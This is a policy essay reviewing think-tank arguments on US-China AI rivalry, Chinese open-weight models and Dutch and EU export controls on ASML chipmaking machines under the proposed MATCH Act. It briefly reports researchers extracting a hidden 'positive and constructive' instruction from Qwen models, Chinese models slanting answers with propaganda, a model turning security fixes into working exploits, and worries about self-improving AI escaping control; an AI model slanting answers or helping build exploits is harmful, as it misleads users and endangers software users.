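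Granados Hernández and Hoerr call distillation "standard industry practice". That is true when a company distils its own models, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 models to improve V3, but Chinese companies are accused of distilling competitors' models without permission. Granados Hernández is a Google Public Policy Fellow at CEPA, and Google signed an open letter against restricting open models, which the article quotes. The accusers also have an interest, since OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to cheap Chinese models.

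Elly Rostoum, in an August 2026 article for CEPA, thinks Washington is blaming theft to avoid acknowledging the talent of Chinese researchers. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, turned down a job at Apple and returned to China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, took both his degrees in China and reportedly recruited his researchers there. Rostoum argues that two Chinese labs could not have reached the frontier without good researchers, whatever the mix of distillation and engineering. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle how much distillation helped.

 

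Rostoum's own strategy also depends on the controls more than Rostoum admits. Rostoum argues that restricting China "has shown its limits" and that compute will decide the race, noting that Huawei can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American companies can get. But Huawei is short of chips partly because export controls keep EUV machines out of China.

### Political bias and licences

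Sarah Cook, an independent researcher, made the political case for worrying about Chinese models in an article for CEPA in February 2026. Earlier critics had focused on subjects that Beijing censors at home, such as Tiananmen and Taiwan. Cook argues that the bias now reaches European security, and relies on three European studies:

- Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek concealed key information about Estonian security and inserted Chinese propaganda. Asked about the atrocities in Bucha, it volunteered that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue".
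- Policy Genome, a non-profit, put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models from different countries. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points.
- The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* tested models from ten companies, including new models built on Chinese ones. None was completely free of Chinese "information guidance".

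The first two are weak evidence. Seven questions can reveal a problem but not how common it is, and an intelligence service is hardly neutral. The Swedish study matters most because it examined what happens after other developers retrain a Chinese model. Bômont and Rühlig had written in 2025 that DeepSeek's censorship applied only to its online version, and the Swedish results are evidence against that. But "none completely free" is a demanding standard, because a model fails it by giving a single slanted answer.

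Cook also reports that researchers got Alibaba's Qwen models to reveal an instruction to keep answers about China "positive and constructive". Models can generate instructions they were never given, so this output is better evidence of a trained tendency than of an actual instruction.

The best example is a local-language chatbot in Uganda, built on Qwen, that repeats Beijing's preferred account of China and softens criticism of Uganda's own government, according to China Media Project research described by the Jamestown Foundation. Such models are spreading quickly. Using figures from late 2025, Cook counts about 2,800 models derived from Qwen, while Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, gives more than 100,000 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by March. The two must be counting different things, but even 2,800 is too many to check by hand.

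Cook proposes modest remedies, saying democracies should warn developers that bias carries over, require companies to disclose which model they built on, and fund open inquiry and efforts to reduce hidden biases. Disclosure would cost little and help buyers in Europe, but neither it nor an American ban would do much for users in Kampala.

Seth Hays, another CEPA fellow, worries instead about the models' licences. In an article for CEPA, Hays points to a Tencent licence that forbids uses that disrespect the "social ethics and moral standards" of other countries, wording close to a Chinese regulation, and warns that Chinese courts would hear any dispute. These terms are a real legal risk for a company using the model. Hays also objects that DeepSeek V3's licence omits a common restriction on using AI in policing and asylum cases, but this complaint is weaker because the MIT licence, which Hays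 praises for its simplicity and which DeepSeek used for R1, omits it too.

Hays wants better licensing standards and would consider laws limiting the use of some Chinese licences. Rostoum calls an outright ban on Chinese open-weight models "genuinely indefensible". Granados Hernández and Hoerr thought in the summer that the opponents of a ban were winning. They reported that nearly 200 start-ups had written to the administration to defend their access to the models.

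### How many months behind?

Researchers often express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the first closed model that did as well, and count the time between the two releases, so the result depends on which test they use.

The gap in general ability between Chinese and American models is small. Simon Willison noted that when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into its own index, found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

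The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the gap at six to seven months as of October. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

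The roundtable's estimate of six to eight months is therefore about right for hacking but too long for general ability. Its participants may have been counting models that American labs haven't released. These measurements leave out such models, along with any stronger ones that Chinese companies haven't released.

If distillation were helping Chinese developers, we would expect them to trail American ones by a steady few months. CNAS (2026) argues that they lock in the gains of each generation of American models they distil. But the pattern would look much the same if they were learning quickly from published research, so we can't tell from the gap which explanation is right.

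A model that lags behind can still do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

### Little hope for a safety deal

On 21 September 2026, two days before Xi arrived in Washington, CEPA published its fellows' expectations for an agreement on AI safety. Allison expected a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks at best, because the two governments mean different things by "risk" and Beijing cares most about protecting the Communist Party. Rostoum thought neither side had much interest in working together on cybersecurity, and said their mid-2010s agreement to stop hacking each other was "pretty much gone now". This doubt does not contradict Rostoum's call in August for crisis hotlines and shared red lines, which was about what the governments should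 do.

Emily Otto is more hopeful. Otto thinks the United States and China both have an interest in keeping control of AI, particularly if AI systems start improving themselves and carry out imprecise instructions with catastrophic results. Otto expects that either government would then try frantically to stop them. Otto wants the United States to set an example by forbidding its labs to fully automate their research.

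A shared interest doesn't guarantee cooperation, because each side would like the other to slow down first. The measured gap makes this worse, because if automated research turned out to be much faster than research with people involved, a Chinese lab a few months behind could overtake American labs that obeyed the ban. Otto's example would therefore have to persuade Beijing quickly. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked for a less one-sided approach, in which Washington would build the capacity to "pace" automated research through international coordination. The think tank IFP recommends using talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

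The summit produced almost exactly Allison's best case. According to Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026), in *CEIAS Considers*, the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027, but Washington announced no easing of export controls. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, fears that people may remember the meeting as a "fatal blunder" that put ceremony before action. That may be too harsh a judgment of the incident channel, which is close to what Rostoum asked for in August. But neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what a lab may build, so American and Chinese companies are as free to automate their research as before.

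## Should Europe follow Washington on chipmaking tools and China?

The Netherlands already partly follows Washington. It bars ASML from selling EUV machines to China and requires licences for the more advanced DUV machines. The dispute in 2026 is about stricter limits on DUV machines, the servicing of machines that Chinese factories already own, and who gets to decide.

### Dutch controls since 2019

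According to Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, the Dutch government withdrew ASML's licence to export EUV machines to China in 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House. In a January 2023 article, Charles Martinet, a master's student who assisted with research at CEPA, wrote that a senior American official had told Dutch diplomats that "good allies" do not sell such equipment to China, and that Washington could stop exports of the American parts ASML needs.

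By the time Martinet wrote, Washington wanted the Dutch to withhold DUV machines from China too, but the two sides disagreed about what counted as "advanced". ASML and Dutch officials saw DUV as the previous generation, while Washington considered any technology advanced if it could benefit the Chinese military. Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive at the time, thought new controls were pointless because China already had the chips used in weapons.

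Neither definition works well, because almost anything can benefit an army and a machine's age is a poor guide to what a determined chipmaker can do with it. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, or AEI, points out that China's largest foundry, SMIC, was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 even though it had no EUV machines. TSMC had reached that generation only four years earlier. Wennink was probably right about weapons, most of which run on older chips, but Washington had the better case on AI chips.

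Martinet expected a deal to depend on American assurances, such as help in replacing ASML's lost sales. Later that month the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly reached an informal understanding to restrict the better lithography machines. They never published the terms, so outsiders can't tell what the Netherlands got in return.

The resulting Dutch rules, which took effect in September 2023, covered ASML's newer "immersion" machines, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the silicon to print finer detail. Two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, stayed outside the Dutch rules for another year, although Washington soon began to require its own licences for selling them to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing for both models. It also confirmed that spare parts and software updates for restricted machines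 need a licence, according to Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls*. Washington had reportedly threatened to use the foreign direct product rule if the Dutch did nothing about servicing, so by tightening their own rules the Dutch at least kept control of the decisions.

### How much of ASML's business is Chinese?

Chinese companies used the delay to stock up. AEI reports that they bought 70% of ASML's immersion machines in 2024. The rush also explains why estimates of ASML's dependence on China differ so much, since they refer to different years:

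| Year | China's share of ASML's sales | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | about 15% | Martinet, for CEPA |
| 2024 | more than a third | AEI |
| 2025 | 27% | CSIS |
| 2026 | about a fifth | Reiners |

China's share of ASML's sales also depends on whether servicing is counted. For 2024, ASML published a share of about 36% for total sales, which include servicing, and 41% for machine sales alone.

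ASML would not lose the full fifth of its sales, either. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. A company with a near-monopoly and booming demand from data centres can survive losing a tenth of its revenue, although the Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes calls the bill "disastrous for ASML". Fortune (2023) quoted a Citi analyst who thought that even a ban on the most advanced DUV machines would not meaningfully change ASML's long-term growth.

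### "You're on your own"

In the August 2025 debate, which also included Cytera, Rostoum took Trump's 15% chip deal as a message to The Hague that "you're on your own", and expected it to push Europeans towards dealing directly with Beijing. Jack Galloway, now a program assistant at CEPA, thought looser controls, tariff-free trade in European chip equipment and the data-centre boom would all raise ASML's sales, which should give Europe the time and leverage to build up its own chip industry.

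Neither forecast has proved very accurate. Weeks later the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, which was not a turn towards Beijing. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. Galloway was right about data centres, but China's share of ASML's sales has fallen since.

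Europe's leverage is also weaker than it looks. Tech Policy Press notes that an ASML division in San Diego, which grew out of the American firm Cymer, builds the light source for ASML's machines. Europe could hardly threaten to withhold machines from American customers while Washington can withhold the light source. However, Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* argues that American chip rules can't work without ASML. That gives The Hague strong leverage in negotiating controls on China, but not much for anything else.

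### What the MATCH Act would do

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that Washington has not substantively updated its own controls on chipmaking tools since December 2024. Members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to update those controls by law. The original version would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and placed special restrictions on five named Chinese chip companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

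A replacement text that a member offered in committee that month, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), leaves more to officials. It would work like this:

1. Within 90 days, US officials identify "key chokepoint" equipment and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. One test is whether China or another hostile country makes comparable equipment in high volume.
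2. American diplomats ask allies to control that equipment for the whole of China, to presume refusal of any supplies to the advanced factories, and to require a licence for servicing machines there.
3. After 240 days, with one possible extension of 60 days, the Commerce Department extends US controls to equipment from any ally that has not complied. It can restrict the American components inside the equipment, or claim authority over foreign goods with any controlled American content at all.
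4. Commerce may lift those controls once the ally adopts equivalent ones. The law expires after five years.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, reports that the bill gives allies 150 days, rather than the 240 in the original bill.

Nick Reiners writes in Bandwidth that the act would in effect ban ASML from selling new machines to China and servicing the old ones. But the servicing rule in the April text applies only to factories that make advanced chips. Reiners also expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly to apply the law. Officials would have some discretion, because they would choose the equipment and factories and decide on licences. But under the April text, Commerce "shall" act against allies who don't comply, and a president who wanted to spare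 ASML could delay that only once.

### The case for tighter controls

AEI wants tighter controls because Chinese foundries are using repeated exposures to make AI chips on DUV machines. SMIC's 5-nanometre process may cost 40–50% more than TSMC's, and as few as 20% of its chips may work. Chinese companies accept the cost because they can't buy EUV machines.

AEI estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 90 suitable immersion machines in 2024 alone. Each can expose at least 275 silicon wafers an hour, so running non-stop they could manage

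90 × 275 × 8,760 hours ≈ 217 million exposures a year.

A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and the factory has to double or quadruple about a dozen of them. At about 100 exposures per wafer, one year's tool purchases could in theory print roughly two million wafers a year. Huawei wants 1.6 million AI dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) in 2026. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and only 20% work, it yields 12 good ones, so Huawei needs about 133,000 wafers, less than a tenth of that capacity.

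Real factories fall well short of that ceiling, and many of these machines print ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Even so, the calculation supports AEI's warning that China already has enough machines for Huawei's plans. But two of AEI's three remedies would then come too late for the 2026 target, because controls based on what a machine can do and a countrywide presumption of refusal mainly stop new purchases. AEI also says China still has only 1–2% of the chipmaking capacity of the US-led industry. If China has plenty of machines but makes few AI chips, something else must be holding it back, perhaps low yields or the shortages of memory and packaging that AEI mentions.

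The third remedy, ending servicing, would hurt chipmaking in China much sooner. DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does it on site. Without it, output could start to fall within a year.

Some participants in CEPA's June 2026 roundtable thought this could backfire by leaving China free to reverse engineer the machines. The summary doesn't explain how, but they probably meant that a chipmaker that depends on ASML's engineers has good reason not to take its machines apart, and would lose that reason if the engineers left. ASML's chief lobbyist in Washington attended, and the argument suits the company very well.

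It still has some force, but probably less than the participants feared. China owns several hundred immersion machines and could already spare one to study. Copying the design is also easier than producing the machines. The Centre for European Reform (2024) argues that China can't replace ASML's machines quickly because it would have to rebuild the whole supply chain at once, including optics from the German firm Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf.

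Chinese toolmakers are trying to build their own immersion machines anyway. AEI cites SMIC's tests of one designed for 28-nanometre chips as evidence of the loophole, but that machine comes from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up, so no Dutch export rule would have stopped SMIC from getting it. A servicing ban would probably cut China's chip production sharply in the next few years and make its chipmakers more eager to buy Chinese tools after that. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how decisive one thinks those few years will be for AI.

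### Why Reiners thinks pressure would backfire

Reiners urges caution for a different reason, that Europe would suffer for a policy it doesn't share. When Beijing restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures, it made sure that European companies suffered too. Reiners thinks it would readily make an example of the Netherlands. The Nexperia case makes that plausible, and AEI itself expects retaliation. Beijing has also created a legal basis for retaliating. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, describes regulations of 7 April that allow countermeasures against foreign laws that reach too far.

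Reiners also argues that the EU's policy towards China, although much tougher than it was, remains defensive and aims to protect European industry from Chinese overcapacity and Chinese control of supply chains. European governments don't share Washington's interest in undermining Chinese AI, and the EU even benefits when Chinese models compete with those of closed American labs.

The point about competition complicates the case for a common front. European companies gain from cheap open-weight models, and Europe would have less bargaining power if all its suppliers were American. But Reiners doesn't weigh this commercial interest against the security risks of stronger Chinese AI, and a government worried about Chinese cyberattacks might reasonably pay more for its models.

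Reiners says "there is a deal to be done" in which European governments would back up their tough talk with concrete de-risking, starting with better coordination among themselves. The natural American concession in return would be to stop forcing Europe to copy US policy, since Reiners warns that such pressure would strengthen anti-American and pro-Chinese politicians.

### The Dutch campaign against the bill

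The Dutch government objects mainly to the way the bill would bind it. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the bill goes "way too far" and that the Dutch "will not simply be told what to do". If the bill passes, the government will ask the US administration not to enforce it. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December, and The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that he plans to appeal directly to Congress.

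Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that European controls work without leakage. He may well be right about illegal sales, but the American complaint is about machines that ASML sold to China legally.

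The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of the annual defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress is still negotiating whether the final version will include the MATCH Act. 葉 expects a final vote before the year-end recess. A senior European official said the White House had answered the EU's questions by calling the bill Congress's initiative.

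### Could the EU have one list?

CEPA's *Tech 2030* calls for a single EU export control list. The EU's regulation on dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, has for years included a common list of items that need an export licence. But national authorities issue the licences, and a government may add its own items on grounds of public security, as the Dutch did with DUV machines.

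This arrangement exists because export controls involve both trade policy, which belongs to the EU, and national security, which under the EU treaty "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU can therefore require a licence for a machine, but the Dutch government decides whether ASML gets it, so two countries can apply the same list and reach opposite decisions about the same Chinese customer.

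Even the common list has been slow to change. It traditionally follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that works by consensus and includes Russia, which has blocked many updates since 2022. In 2025 the European Commission added some of the blocked items, including chipmaking equipment, after member states agreed to control them. So the law is less of an obstacle when governments already agree.

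A common European decision would make it harder for Beijing to punish the Netherlands alone. It would also cover ASML suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf, from which Chinese toolmakers could try to buy parts directly. But the Dutch government's best argument against following Washington is that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, as Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November. The same argument applies to the European Commission, so if the government means it, it will be reluctant to hand over its licensing.

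### What Europe would get in return

*Tech 2030* also proposes a semiconductor pact between the United States, the EU and Britain. It recommends that Europeans build up their own strengths without protectionism, an approach it calls "digital pragmatism". In return, Washington would assure Europe that it won't cut off supplies of advanced technology.

The pact is the wrong group for controlling chipmaking tools because it does not include Japan. Japan's Nikon and Canon make DUV machines, Tokyo Electron makes other essential equipment, and Japan took part in the 2023 understanding. If controls left Japan out, Chinese factories could buy tools from Japanese companies instead.

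The assurance is the bigger problem. The MATCH Act would direct the Commerce Department to use Europe's dependence on American components to pressure it, which *Tech 2030* wants Washington to promise not to do. The act also offers allies very little, since the April text asks officials to report on what "additional incentives" might persuade them but doesn't provide any. In 2023 the Dutch economics minister, Micky Adriaansens, already wanted something substantial in exchange for new restrictions.

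The case for a more independent European course is strong on chipmaking tools. Washington has asked the Dutch to give up sales for security while letting Nvidia sell China better chips for a fee. If the next administration changes the policy again, ASML will still have lost its customers, and Chinese toolmakers will have had years to win them over. Europe also bears much of the retaliation but has little say in the policy that provokes it.

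Full independence would be slow and very expensive, because ASML would need a European replacement for the Cymer light source and for many smaller American parts. A more modest step European governments can take now is to set controls by their own judgement of the Chinese threat, which might lead them close to Washington's position. The Hague already licenses spare parts and software updates for restricted machines, so it could be much stricter with advanced Chinese factories without any new American law. It would have more reason to do so if Congress first removed the threat to ASML's components from the bill.
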